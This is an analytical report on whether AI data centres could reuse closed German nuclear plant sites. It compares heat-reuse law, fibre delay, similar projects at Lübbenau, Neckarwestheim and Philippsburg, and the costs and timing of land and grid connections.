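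The coolant leaves Nvidia's racks at 55°C, which is also too cool for many German district heating networks, as they send out water at 80°C or more. Large heat pumps can close the gap, but they use extra electricity, which the bill would leave out of the PUE calculation. Newer or smaller networks can run at lower temperatures. At Lübbenau, the local supplier is to take heat at up to 50°C from 2028.

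The 2023 Act already exempts an operator from the minimum if a nearby municipality agrees with it to build or allow a heat network within ten years, or if a network operator doesn't accept its offer of heat at cost within six months. The bill would add the exception that matters most for remote sites, covering operators who show through a cost-benefit analysis that connecting to an existing or planned heat network is not technically and economically reasonable. They would then only have to leave enough space for the heat equipment in case a customer appeared later.

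According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update*, the government intends this exception especially for large AI data centres, because places with enough grid capacity often lack heat networks. Most of PreussenElektra's sites fit this description. The cost-benefit analysis might be harder to pass at Grafenrheinfeld, which is only a few kilometres from the city of Schweinfurt.

Critics think the exception is too generous. Jendrischik reports an estimate by two Fraunhofer ISI researchers, together with Burtscher of the environmental group Umweltinstitut München and Julian Bothe of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that the looser rules would waste almost 80 TWh of heat by 2045, worth 5.8 billion euros at the current gas price. They assume that data centres would keep reusing 2.3% of their heat under the looser rules, compared with 20% under the existing ones. That probably overstates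 how much heat the existing rules would have saved, since many remote data centres would have used one of the old exceptions anyway. Bitkom says operators are willing to supply heat without profit but need suitable customers, which is true at Brokdorf.

Fines probably won't decide the matter. Under the bill, a data centre that breaks the PUE or heat rules risks a fine of up to 100,000 euros, which is about what the 500 MW data centre in the example would spend on electricity in two hours.

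### Data lines and delay

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes one millisecond to go 100 kilometres and back. A cable route from Brokdorf to the internet exchange in Frankfurt might be 600 kilometres long, which would add 6 milliseconds to each request. Equipment along the way adds a little more.

This delay hardly matters for training an AI model. The chips constantly exchange results, but over short cables inside the building, and no user is waiting for an answer. The training data has to arrive beforehand. A 400 gigabit per second line could carry 60 terabytes of text, enough to train a large language model, in 20 minutes, and ten petabytes of video in a little over two days.

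The exception is a training job that runs across several data centres at once. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which would take 40 seconds to send over the same line, and the chips might need to exchange that much repeatedly. The operator would have to lease many lines or use training methods that exchange data less often.

Live services differ in how much delay they can tolerate. A chatbot user usually waits several tenths of a second for the first word while the model processes the question, and would not notice another 6 milliseconds. That delay would matter to a bank that writes every transaction to two data centres at once, because each transaction has to wait for the distant copy. Such customers want sites within about 100 kilometres of each other, and share traders who compete over millionths of a second need to be closer still. A former nuclear site could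 therefore serve most AI users but would struggle to attract some of the customers who pay for space in Frankfurt.

The sites probably have some fibre already. Grid operators commonly run it inside the earth wire at the top of their pylons to control the grid, and some lease out spare fibres. A large data centre would want at least two separate routes, so that a digger accidentally cutting one wouldn't disconnect it, and the second might need a new trench. At roughly 100 euros per metre, 20 kilometres would cost about 2 million euros, which is negligible for a project of this size.

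## What other projects at old power plants show

A large data centre is under construction at the site of an old German coal plant, but owners of closed nuclear plants have mostly chosen battery storage so far. The best-documented plan for a data centre at a German nuclear site, at Neckarwestheim in Baden-Württemberg, would put it on unused land just outside the plant.

### Lübbenau

The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, broke ground on a data centre at Lübbenau in Brandenburg on 17 November 2025. It is spending 11 billion euros, its largest investment in a single project, and its cloud company, STACKIT, will run the data centre. Schwarz Digits, the group's IT division, says the connected load will be about 200 MW at first. Three buildings are due by the end of 2027.

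Construction seems to be on schedule. The shells of two modules were complete when reporters toured the site on 18 August 2026, according to Lausitzer Rundschau's *Rechenzentrum in Lübbenau*. In early November, Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Boom lässt Strombedarf von Rechenzentren stark steigen* (2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the opening date.

Schwarz reused little besides the land. The lignite plant closed in 1996, 29 years before the ground-breaking, and the builders recycled what was left of it. The project includes a new substation, according to Techzine's *Lidl’s parent company set to build 200MW German datacenter*. Schwarz did not explain in its announcement how it got the grid connection, the detail that would matter most to PreussenElektra. Schwarz may have taken over a project that someone else had prepared, and the connection could have come with it. This is only a guess,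 based on the address of Data Block II, the company that applied for the emergency generators. The address is in a village north of Berlin, far from Schwarz's headquarters, although a Schwarz property company represents Data Block II.

The application also gives some idea of the data centre's real size. DATA Block II GmbH's *Antrag nach § 4 BImSchG Notstromversorgung mit Dieselmotoranlagen* (2025) covers diesel engines for six modules, which together could burn fuel at a rate of 571 MW. Engines of this kind turn roughly 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity:

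571 MW × 0.4 ≈ 230 MW

That is close to 200 MW plus some spare engines, so the 200 MW may well be the load of all six modules. Schwarz's plan to install up to 100,000 GPUs also supports this, since they would need about 200 MW at 2 kilowatts each. If so, the three modules due in 2027 might draw only about 100 MW. But Schwarz could have decided not to back up all of its computing, in which case the full campus would draw more power than the diesel engines suggest.

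The emergency generators needed their own lengthy approval procedure. Brandenburg's environment agency, the Landesamt für Umwelt, announced the application in May 2025 in *Errichtung und Betrieb einer Notstromversorgung mit Dieselmotoranlagen für das Rechenzentrum DC2* and required an environmental impact assessment. Data Block II asked for permission to lay the generator foundations for the first three modules before the agency decided on the whole plant. The 500 MW example would need more than twice as many engines at any site.

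Lübbenau is good evidence that a company will pay billions to build on an old power plant site in rural Germany, but weak evidence about nuclear sites, because Schwarz needed no radiation clearance, had no spent fuel next door and did not have to work around years of remaining demolition. Schwarz also doesn't insist on old power plants. In August 2026 it announced another data centre costing billions, at Dummerstorf near Rostock. *Near Rostock* (2026) reports that wind power was the decisive reason for the location, and Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe baut riesiges Rechenzentrum bei Rostock* (2026) also names the existing wind farms as a factor. PreussenElektra's sites at Brokdorf and Unterweser could offer the same advantage, but so could much of the north German coast.

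### EnBW's two plans for Neckarwestheim

EnBW is also dismantling two reactors at Neckarwestheim, on the river Neckar, which closed in 2011 and April 2023. There are two data centre proposals for the site, which are easy to confuse.

The larger one dates from autumn 2025. *EnBW Eyes Former Nuclear Site for AI Data Center*, a short news item from osna.fm, reports that EnBW's chief executive, Georg Stamatelopoulos, offered the site for one of five very large AI data centres that the EU wants to support, citing its strong grid connection and fibre lines. EnBW would mainly have supplied land and infrastructure, while investors bid for the EU's support. The item names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz as interested companies. It isn't clear what became of the offer. The EU has in mind about 100,000 advanced chips per centre. Schwarz plans to fit that many on 13 hectares at Lübbenau, so EnBW would have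 needed a plot of around that size.

The second project is smaller and much further along. In 2024 EnBW's grid subsidiary, Netze BW, asked its sister company EnBW Kernkraft, which is dismantling the reactors, for land to build a pilot AI data centre. EnBW Kernkraft then tested 14 possible layouts in and around the plant. Verwaltungsgemeinschaft Lauffen's *Flächennutzungsplan 2. Änderung der 2. Fortschreibung* (2025), a draft land-use plan by the joint planning authority for Neckarwestheim and two neighbouring municipalities, describes the results. The data centre needed a single plot of at least two hectares, about 155 by 130 metres, and construction had to start in the second quarter of 2027.

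| Location | Layouts tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine halls, alone or with the land around them | 6 | Halls alone too small; larger plots too close to the dismantling, and in two cases also to the spent fuel storage |
| Car parks | 2 | Possible effects on the nuclear facilities; one also too exposed to a public road |
| Storage halls on the plant's grounds | 1 | Possible effects on the nuclear facilities; not free in time |
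| Ground under the cooling tower | 1 | Not free before about 2030 |
| Fields and a farm nearby | 3 | Too visible and too hard to protect |
| Unused land at the edge of an old quarry | 1 | Recommended |

EnBW Kernkraft rejected most of the plots on the plant's own grounds because it could not guarantee that a data centre there would leave the nuclear facilities unaffected. This requirement protects the dismantling work as well as the spent fuel. It would presumably apply at most of PreussenElektra's sites too, and could rule out plots that look empty on a map. The planning authority estimates that planning and dismantling a plant takes around 20 years. It calls direct reuse of the grounds during that period "naturally difficult", a judgement it repeats in a paper for its committee, Verwaltungsgemeinschaft Lauffen's *2. Änderung der 2. Fortschreibung des Flächennutzungsplans* (2025).

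The recommended plot borders the plant's grounds and has never been built on, although planners earmarked part of it for a third reactor decades ago. Most of it is now woodland, which Netze BW needs a permit to clear, and the rest is farmland. Ecologists have found sand lizards at the edges of the wood and endangered birds in it. About 2.9 hectares lie in a green belt that regional planners want to keep free of buildings. Because the data centre couldn't use the old plant site itself, the project doesn't spare untouched land, a benefit developers often cite when they praise such sites.

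EnBW Kernkraft owns or manages land that it wants used, so its praise for the location deserves less trust than its reasons for rejecting 13 of the 14 layouts. It says the data centre could use existing grid connections, data lines, roads and security arrangements, and that the site meets practically all the official requirements for a highly secure data centre. The plant does have connections at 380, 110 and 20 kV, but in July 2025 the grid operators were still reviewing the applications for the data centre's power supply. So even here, the new user did not automatically get the reactors' grid connection.

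The plan gives no figure for power. The building zone covers about 3.5 hectares, which would hold about 55 MW at the power density of the Lübbenau project, or 95 MW at that of the Engrida project in Philippsburg. That would use as much electricity as very roughly 100,000 to 200,000 households, which fits Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Ärger in Neckarwestheim*, where the demand is compared to that of a city.

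A data centre of this size could connect at 110 kV. Netze BW runs the regional grid at that voltage, so it might have to decide on an application for its own project.

Noise looks manageable in rough early calculations, and the planners had ordered a more detailed model. Engineers assumed that every fan, pump and transformer would run at full load day and night, with a 10-metre earth bank between the building and the village. The calculated noise level was at least 8 decibels below the strictest night limit of 35 decibels. German rules treat noise at least 6 decibels below a limit as irrelevant.

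Neckarwestheim's municipal council approved the first draft of the building plan on 23 July 2025. A year later, the village was divided over EnBW's planned data centre. In September 2026, EnBW spent three and a half hours explaining its plans for the area (Bubenheimer 2026, *Geplantes Rechenzentrum der EnBW in Neckarwestheim bewegt weiter die Gemüter*). By then the plans also included a solar park and a battery in place of the cooling tower. Bubenheimer had reported on the battery in August (2026, *Batteriespeicher statt AKW-Kühlturm*). EnBW told the council about the battery, the data centre and the progress of dismantling (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Kraftwerksareal in Neckarwestheim*). In November, supporters and opponents went together to see what such a building might look like. The data centre was still only a plan, and people doubted that it would replace the millions the nuclear plant had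 brought in (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *Streit in Neckarwestheim*).

Under the 2025 draft, the data centre would open in the first quarter of 2028, less than a year after construction starts. That schedule was optimistic even before the dispute. Still, Neckarwestheim is the closest match to PreussenElektra's situation, with a recently closed reactor, stored fuel and a strong grid node. It suggests that a first building of 50 to 100 MW can fit beside such a plant while crews dismantle it. The case for 500 MW is much weaker, because a data centre anywhere near that size would not fit on the recommended plot.

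### Uniper's power plant sites

Uniper has a more ambitious plan on paper. In 2026 it identified more than ten of its power plant sites as suitable for data centres. Three are at an advanced stage of development, according to The Next Web's *Germany’s Uniper pivots to data centres with a €5bn plan*. E.ON created Uniper in 2016 to hold most of its coal and gas plants but kept its German nuclear plants, which PreussenElektra now manages.

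The 5 billion euros in that headline is roughly what Uniper plans to invest in its whole strategy by 2030, not a budget for data centres. More than half is for flexible power generation, which can start when wind and sun fall short. Renewables take another share, leaving well under 2.5 billion euros for everything else, less than a quarter of what Schwarz is spending at Lübbenau alone. Uniper must therefore expect other companies to pay for most of the buildings and chips. It would earn its money from long-term electricity contracts and direct supply from its own power stations.

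The Next Web reports that one project in Britain is already "completed" but doesn't name it. The word could mean that a data centre is running or only that a prepared plot has been sold.

The Next Web makes the same case for Uniper's sites that the October press reports made for PreussenElektra's. The case is stronger for a plant that still runs, because its permits and contracts are in use and it can supply electricity. Uniper also had a reason to sound confident, because the German government owned 99.12% of it and was preparing to sell, and a list of future data centre customers makes a company more attractive to buyers.

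In August, Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Uniper will Rechenzentren an Kraftwerksstandorten ansiedeln* (2026) reported that Uniper was following RWE in wanting to locate data centres at its power plant sites. Companies looking for an old power plant site in Germany will therefore have many options, including many that were never nuclear. PreussenElektra probably has to compete more with these sites than with undeveloped land.

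### Batteries and a fusion plant

EnBW has moved faster with its 400 MW battery at Philippsburg. It presented the project to the town council in July 2025, according to ElectricNet (2025), and has since started building. According to EnBW's *Construction begins on large-scale battery energy storage system (BESS)*, the battery should be fully operational by the end of 2027. EnBW is first testing two systems in a pilot plant. It is paying for the project without subsidies.

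Philippsburg is also the clearest German example of nuclear land being freed early. EnBW blew up the plant's two cooling towers in May 2020, less than five months after the second reactor closed and while spent fuel was still cooling there. TransnetBW then built its converter on the cleared ground. At Neckarwestheim, by contrast, EnBW Kernkraft said it could not clear the cooling tower before about 2030, partly because the newer reactor had to be free of fuel first and partly because nobody had yet planned the demolition. Years of preparation seem to explain much of the difference. PreussenElektra could therefore free some land sooner than its dismantling dates suggest if it started planning now and the regulators agreed.

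A battery is easier to accommodate beside a reactor under demolition than a data centre is. It consists mostly of containers and needs few staff. Its owner can also earn money from the electricity market without first finding a tenant.

The Philippsburg battery draws up to 400 MW when it charges, but this is little evidence that the grid there has enough firm capacity left for a 400 MW data centre. The battery can charge when the wind is strong and the lines have room, and stop when the wind drops or the lines are full. A data centre would need the same power even on the evening of the year when the grid is most strained.

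A large battery with its own substation is planned at Brunsbüttel, a closed nuclear plant a short way down the Elbe from Brokdorf. The town council approved the plans on 25 November 2025, according to the planning document *Begründung mit Umweltbericht zum vorhabenbezogenen Bebauungsplan Nr. 91* (Springer, Rodeck and Schwarz, 2025). PreussenElektra has chosen a battery for Brokdorf as well, so the two projects could end up using the same regional power lines.

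In March 2025, RWE signed a declaration of intent with the start-up Focused Energy and the state government for a fusion plant at Biblis. RWE gives up little by waiting, because it needs years to finish dismantling the old plant anyway, and the site keeps its value whether or not fusion succeeds. The main lesson for PreussenElektra is that local politicians may want something grander than battery containers. An AI data centre might have the same appeal as a fusion plant.

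### Abroad

An older example is the Widows Creek coal plant in Alabama, where Google announced a data centre in 2015. The plant was about to close, and Google gave the existing power lines as one of its reasons. Construction began in 2018, and the data centre is now running. So at least one fossil-fuel site has shown that a grid built for a power station can serve a data centre.

There seems to be no well-known case of a large AI data centre operating on the site of a closed nuclear power plant. There may be a small one, or an approved project that has had little attention outside its region. But a successful large one would be an obvious example for PreussenElektra to cite, and World Nuclear News does not report either company citing one.

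The American projects that sound most similar to the German plan differ in their sites and power supply. The Trump administration wants data centres on Cold War sites that belong to the federal government, many of which made or processed nuclear material for weapons and never sold electricity. Developers there plan new gas-fired power stations, so these projects don't test whether an old plant's grid connection can be reused. They do suggest that a nuclear past doesn't put off AI companies.

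### How close the cases are

| Project | Former use of the site | Who leads it | Stage in late 2026 | What it reuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, Lübbenau | Coal plant | Future user | Under construction | Cleared land |
| Google, Alabama | Coal plant | Future user | Running | Land and power lines |
| Uniper, more than ten sites | Power plants, some still running | Plant owner | Three advanced; one British project completed | Land, grid connections and power supply |
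| Netze BW, Neckarwestheim | Unused land beside a nuclear plant | Plant owner's group | In planning | Roads, data lines, security and perhaps grid connections |
| Engrida, Philippsburg | Industrial park near a nuclear plant | Developer | Seeking an investor | Nuclear plant's grid node |
| EnBW battery, Philippsburg | Nuclear plant | Plant owner | Under construction | Land and grid node |
| Fusion plant, Biblis | Nuclear plant | Start-up, with plant owner and state | Declared aim for 2035 | Land |

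The two large data centres that have got beyond planning are both on coal sites, and in both cases the company that wanted the computing power also paid for the building. Schwarz did not need to find a tenant for Lübbenau because the data centre was for its own use. Plant owners have been slower with data centres, though EnBW has shown at Philippsburg that an owner can move quickly when it builds something it can run itself.

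There are too few cases to conclude that nuclear sites don't work. Most German reactors closed in 2011 or later, and AI data centres of several hundred megawatts are newer still. By comparison, there were 29 years to find a new use for the coal plant at Lübbenau. If Netze BW keeps to its timetable, construction at Neckarwestheim will start by the end of June 2027, and PreussenElektra will be able to see how a company builds a data centre next to a reactor that is being dismantled.

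## Whether reuse would save money and time

The press reports of October treated the savings as more or less obvious. Written out as an argument, the claim needs four premises:

1. A former nuclear site has useful things that an empty field lacks.
2. An AI data centre can use them.
3. They make up a large share of the cost of a data centre, or they decide when it can open.
4. The site's nuclear past doesn't add as much cost and delay as they save.

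The sites have industrial land and a strong switchyard next door. A data centre can use the land, and the switchyard if TenneT has spare capacity, but hardly any of the old cooling equipment or buildings. The nuclear past will be a serious handicap on the plant's own grounds for years, but only a minor one on a field outside the fence. Reuse would save little money, because land and a grid connection are a very small part of a data centre's budget, but it could save a good deal of time.

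### What the 500 MW example would cost

Most of the money for an AI data centre goes on chips. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that builds many of Nvidia's systems, expects a data centre full of Vera Rubin racks to cost up to 47 billion dollars per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes 3,557 racks at roughly 9.1 million dollars each, or about 69% of the total. At this rate, 500 MW would cost up to 23.5 billion dollars, or about 20.4 billion euros at an assumed 1.15 dollars to the euro.

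Foxconn's figure may be somewhat high. The bank Morgan Stanley has estimated about 8 million dollars per rack, which would lower the cost for 500 MW by 2 billion dollars.

IB Interview Questions, a website for people seeking jobs in investment banking, estimates that electrical systems make up roughly 40 to 50% of a data centre's cost excluding the racks, cooling 15 to 20%, and the building and land another 15 to 20%. It is a weak source, but its percentages give believable numbers when applied to the example.

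| Part of the data centre | Share of total | Billion euros |
|---|---|---|
| Racks with chips | 69% | 14.1 |
| Electrical equipment | 12–16% | 2.5–3.2 |
| Cooling | 5–6% | 1.0–1.3 |
| Building and land | 5–6% | 1.0–1.3 |
| Fitting-out, fees and reserves | 3–9% | 0.6–1.9 |

Analysts at the research firm Bernstein came to a similar result, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. They put generators and turbines at about 6% of total spending, transformers at 5%, and uninterruptible power supplies (the batteries that take over until the generators start) at 4%. In the example, those three would cost 3.1 billion euros, near the top of the range for electrical equipment. Bernstein's 4% for cooling is a little lower than the table's figure.

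### If the land and the connection were free

Suppose PreussenElektra gave the land away and the tenant paid nothing for its grid connection. The estimates below use typical German prices, and any of them could be off by half.

| Item | Assumption | Million euros |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 20 to 30 hectares at 50 to 150 euros per square metre | 10–45 |
| Line to the switchyard | 5 to 10 km at 3 million euros per km | 15–30 |
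| The data centre's own substation | 380 kV switchgear and several large transformers | 60–150 |
| One-off contribution to the grid operator | 80 to 120 euros per kilowatt | 40–60 |

The total saving is 125 to 285 million euros, or 0.6 to 1.4% of the 20.4 billion cost. A landlord who builds the data centre but leaves the racks to the tenant would spend about 6.4 billion, and so would save 2 to 4.5%.

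American land prices suggest a similar amount. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield found that land with a power supply cost an average of 584,000 dollars per megawatt in the main US markets in 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to IB Interview Questions. For 500 MW that is 292 million dollars, or about 254 million euros. The firm's 2024 average for ordinary data centre land was 244,000 dollars per acre, as Quartz (2026) reports, so 25 hectares would have cost about 15 million dollars. Buyers evidently pay nearly all of the higher price for the power, and part of that for getting it soon.

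The real saving at a former nuclear plant would be much smaller than this. The tenant would still need a new application and probably its own substation, and would still pay the contribution to the grid operator. PreussenElektra wants profitable uses for its sites, so it would presumably charge what the land is worth. The remaining saving is the shorter line, worth 15 to 30 million euros, or about a tenth of a percent of the total. If security fences, extra checks and awkward foundations raised the cost of the facility by 1%, they would add 64 million euros, which is more than the shorter line would save.

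Even if an old river intake saved a tenth of the cooling budget, which seems generous, it would add at most 130 million euros to the saving. Free land and a free connection would bring the total saving to only 2%.

In theory, reuse could just about save the "billions" TechRadar mentions. Someone would have to build 500 MW at each of the seven sites, at a total cost of more than 140 billion euros, and get all the land and grid connections free. That would save between 0.9 and 2 billion euros.

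### The same saving as a yearly cost

Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so comparing upfront costs understates how much chips dominate the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI, a research group, accounts for this in its model of a typical American 1 GW data centre by converting each purchase into a yearly cost, like a loan instalment, based on the interest rate and how long the item lasts. In the model, each dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year, compared with 13 cents for each dollar spent on the facility.

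With these factors, the racks in the 500 MW example cost 3.4 billion euros a year and the rest of the facility 0.8 billion. Electricity adds nearly half a billion, bringing the total to about 4.7 billion. Free land and a free connection would save 16 to 37 million euros a year, as much as cutting the power price by half a cent to one cent per kilowatt-hour.

For an investor, the lifetime of the computing equipment is a far larger uncertainty than the price of the land. Epoch AI calculates that a 1 GW data centre would cost about 13 billion dollars a year if the equipment lasted three years and 7 billion if it lasted seven. For a 500 MW centre, the difference would be 2.6 billion euros a year.

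### Two German budgets that are hard to compare

The Schwarz Group has published budgets for a data centre on an old power plant site at Lübbenau and for another on new land at Dummerstorf, near Rostock. At Lübbenau it plans to spend 11 billion euros on an initial 200 MW, or 55 million per megawatt. At Dummerstorf it plans to spend 5.6 billion euros on 240 MW, or 23 million per megawatt, according to *Schwarz Group Plans €5.6bn Data Center In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, Germany* (Oladimeji, 2026). The old power plant site therefore looks more than twice as expensive per megawatt.

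The budgets almost certainly cover different things. Schwarz Digits calls the 11 billion a total investment volume and mentions up to 100,000 GPUs, but does not say how many of them this includes. At Foxconn's costs, a 200 MW facility would cost about 2.5 billion euros without the racks. That would leave 8.5 billion, or 85,000 euros for each of 100,000 GPUs. A Vera Rubin GPU costs about 110,000 euros, including its share of the rack, so the money would be enough if Schwarz bought some older or cheaper chips. Part of the 11 billion may also be for a later expansion beyond 200 MW.

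Oladimeji doesn't say whether the Dummerstorf budget includes chips. By the same method, the facility would cost about 3 billion euros, and the remaining 2.6 billion would buy enough Vera Rubin racks to fill a little over a third of it. Schwarz might plan to do that, or to fill the halls with ordinary cloud servers, which are much cheaper.

The two projects differ by 32 million euros per megawatt. Land and connection together account for only 0.25 to 0.6 million per megawatt, so the choice of site can explain at most about 2% of the difference, and the comparison can't show how much reuse saves. Besides wind power, Dummerstorf offers a possible 380 kV connection and room to grow to 1 GW by 2045, neither of which depends on an old power plant.

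### What decides the opening date

*NRW als KI-Standort*, by the German Economic Institute economists Demary and Küper (2026), identifies grid connections and equipment delivery times as the infrastructure bottlenecks that slow the expansion of AI computing in North Rhine-Westphalia. It also describes a Cushman & Wakefield index that ranks data centre locations by 16 factors. Available power, available land and the size of the local market have the most weight, electricity prices and fibre have a medium weight, and water has a low one. This fits the idea that developers care more about how soon they can build on a site than about how cheap it is.

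A large project has two long sequences of work that can run in parallel. The durations below are rough estimates for a substation with spare capacity. Only the construction time comes from an actual schedule, the one at Lübbenau.

| Step | Time | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use plan and permits | 1.5 to 2 years | Control of the land |
| Construction of the first halls | 2 years | Permits |
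| Grid application and offer | 1 year | An open application round |
| Line, substation and transformers | 3 to 4 years | Grid offer |
| Installation of racks | Up to 6 months | Finished halls, power and cooling |

The installation can start once both chains are complete:

start of installation = the later of (permits + construction) and (grid offer + connection works)

If a developer began in January 2027, the halls would be ready between mid-2030 and January 2031, and power would arrive between January 2031 and January 2032. Waiting for the power connection would therefore delay the opening by six to twelve months. Getting the connection three years sooner would bring the opening forward only by those six to twelve months, because the halls would not be ready any earlier.

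A new 380 kV overhead line needs its own planning approval, and neighbours can object to the route. Building beside the switchyard avoids most of that, which might save a year. Power would then arrive between January 2030 and January 2031. In the quick case, the halls would be finished after the power connection, so the data centre would open only six months earlier. In the slow case, it would open a year earlier.

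Delays caused by the site's nuclear past could easily cancel this gain. If questions about the neighbouring reactor added a year to the permits, the slow case would save no time, and the quick case would finish six months later than the same building in a field. A year's delay is plausible. At Neckarwestheim, construction of a much smaller building is planned to start almost three years after EnBW first searched for a plot.

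Large transformers are a further problem because manufacturers often take several years to deliver one. Prices have risen by 77 to 95% since 2019, according to *Everything that is built around the chips*, a newsletter from the Indian broker Groww. A former plant may still have its transformers, and a working one could be worth more than the land. But those at PreussenElektra's newer plants date from the 1980s, so they are near the end of a normal service life, and their low-voltage side is designed to match a generator's voltage. They might still serve as a stopgap while new ones are on order.

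All of this assumes that the substation has spare capacity. If it doesn't, the grid operator has to reinforce its lines first, and the wait for power can be as long as ten years, as it is around Frankfurt. The grid connection then determines when the data centre can open, so a site with spare capacity can open years earlier than one without.

American building times are often much shorter, but Epoch AI's figures for the big US projects would leave out most of the permitting and much of the wait for power. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible to the first sign of a live electrical load.

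### What an earlier start is worth

A data centre that opens a year early starts earning income a year sooner, but it also has to pay for its chips and electricity sooner, so the gain is only the difference between that income and those costs.

Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?*, from an investors' website, uses a rent of 10 to 15 million dollars per megawatt a year for chips and building together. It takes the range from the analyst Dylan Patel. In the middle of that range, the 500 MW example would earn:

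500 MW × 12.5 million dollars = 6.25 billion dollars, or about 5.4 billion euros a year

After the yearly costs of 4.7 billion, about 0.7 billion would remain, or 60 million a month. Staff and repairs would reduce that a little. At the bottom of the range, the data centre would lose 0.3 billion a year, so starting early would be worth nothing. At the top, it would gain 1.8 billion a year. Even in a good market, starting early may be worth less than this, because a company that starts a year later can buy better chips.

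Still, time is probably worth more than the land and the grid connection. If each month of delay costs 60 million euros, a delay of two to five months would cancel the whole saving from getting both for free. A short line that saved six to twelve months would be worth roughly 350 to 700 million euros.

A delay in getting power costs the most late in a project. A finished building without power would cost its owner up to 0.8 billion euros a year. If the racks had already been delivered, the cost would be 4.2 billion euros a year, because most of the hardware would be losing value without earning anything. A developer therefore needs a reliable connection date, perhaps more than an early one. At a former plant, the grid operator can give such a date only after somebody has applied for a connection.

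### Nvidia's 14 days

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026), Nvidia announced a new design called DSX POD on the same day as PreussenElektra's study, and projects that it could cut AI factory deployment from six months to 14 days. This projection has nothing to do with nuclear sites.

In a conventional project, workers install racks and cables on site, then test the network and the whole cluster step by step. With DSX POD, Nvidia's partners do most of this in a factory. They put the racks into containers, connect and test everything, and ship the finished unit, according to Nvidia's technical blog (2026). Each unit holds seven racks with pipes already in place and runs on 800-volt direct current, according to ServerNews. Foxconn will build the first units in Houston, and Nvidia expects its partners to start deliveries in early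 2027. Mercer notes that the 14 days are a projection that nobody has yet achieved at an operating site.

Preparing the site for the containers involves nearly all the slow work. Before they arrive, the site needs foundations, a power supply, a way to remove heat, external data lines, and permits for all of it. According to the Nvidia blog, crews can do the site work while the factory builds the containers. That saves time on the foundations but not on the grid connection.

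The 14-day projection also has no stated deployment size. At Foxconn's density, the 500 MW example has about 1,780 racks, somewhat more than in Supermicro's plan, so it would need about 254 units. One crew working on one unit at a time, at 14 days each, would take almost ten years. Twenty crews working in parallel would take about six months. However, a developer could open the first units and start earning from them long before the last were ready.

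Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fairly points out that "an AI factory creates value when it starts producing tokens", not when construction ends (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia’s Berlin GTC*). Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Saving five and a half months would be worth some 330 million euros at the middle rent, but any prepared site could offer that saving, including Dummerstorf or a field in Spain.

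Data centre containers could help a little more at a nuclear plant than elsewhere. They need fewer workers on site, so fewer people would have to pass background checks, and they can fit on an oddly shaped plot between demolition areas. But if the operator can't stack them, they would need more land than data halls on several floors.

### When a former nuclear site would be the better choice

The case for reuse is good if the substation has spare capacity and the usual alternatives don't. Suppose TenneT offered 500 MW at Brokdorf for 2031, and the tenant had to be in Germany, perhaps because its customers require it. If the tenant's next-best site had to wait until 2033 for new lines, Brokdorf would be two years ahead. At the middle rent, that lead would be worth around 1.4 billion euros, far more than any plausible saving on land.

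The data centre would also have to stand on land that the nuclear authorities don't need to release, such as a field that PreussenElektra owns outside the fence. The council would have to want the data centre and draw up a land-use plan without a long dispute. Demary and Küper write that people often judge data centres on former power plant land differently from new buildings on untouched rural land, and that industrial regions may accept them more readily. However, the plots with the fewest nuclear complications are often undeveloped, as at Neckarwestheim.

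Reuse is easier to justify if the first stage is small. A developer starting with 100 MW could use a modest plot and perhaps the regional grid, then expand as dismantling frees more land.

### When it would not

Reuse would be a poor choice for any company that can already get power elsewhere. The twelve data centres that received grid offers in December can order transformers now, while a new application from PreussenElektra has to wait for the next round. If that puts the reuse project a year behind, the delay would cost the tenant about 0.7 billion euros, more than it would save even if PreussenElektra gave away the land and paid for the whole connection.

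The same is true if the only available plot lies inside the plant's fence. The tenant would then depend on a demolition schedule that runs to about 2040 at most sites, and one unexpected find of contamination could delay the data centre's opening. A former coal plant offers much the same land and power lines without that risk.

If a battery or a neighbour's data centre takes the remaining capacity first, PreussenElektra's tenant would be unable to use the well-connected switchyard next door. The 25 hectares would then be worth about as much as any other industrial land in the district, or a few tens of millions of euros.

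## Who would build, who would pay and who would be affected

Under the October announcement, PreussenElektra would provide the land and Nvidia would presumably sell the chips. Nobody has agreed to build a data centre, pay for it, run it or rent its computing power.

### The missing roles

The developer obtains the permits and the grid connection and hires the builders. The investor provides the money, the operator keeps the computers running, and the customer uses them. One company can do several of these jobs, as Schwarz does at Lübbenau.

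| Role | PreussenElektra's sites | Telekom, Munich | Schwarz, Lübbenau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | PreussenElektra, at some sites perhaps with minority owners | Owner of an existing data centre | Presumably Schwarz |
| Developer | Nobody yet | Telekom, with its partner Polarise | Schwarz |
| Investor | Nobody yet | One-billion-euro partnership | Schwarz |
| Operator | Nobody yet | Telekom | STACKIT, part of Schwarz |
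| Chip supplier | Presumably Nvidia | Nvidia | Not public |
| Customer | Nobody yet | Industrial companies and AI firms | Schwarz and STACKIT's clients |

The biggest problem is the lack of a customer. In the 500 MW example, the building and its equipment cost about 6.4 billion euros without the racks, and banks rarely lend that much before a tenant with good credit has signed a long lease. E.ON could pay for part of it, but the full 20.4 billion euros, including racks, is more than two years of the group's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and E.ON also has grids to expand. PreussenElektra is therefore more likely to be a landlord.

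### How Nvidia worked with Telekom

In June 2025, Nvidia announced that it would build an AI factory in Germany (NVIDIA, 2025), but Deutsche Telekom did most of the work. Telekom supplies the data centre, operations, sales and security, while Nvidia supplies the chips and other hardware, according to Langkamp in *AI Turbo for Gigafactories*. The software company SAP adds a platform for business applications. Early users include the robot maker Agile Robots and the American AI search company Perplexity.

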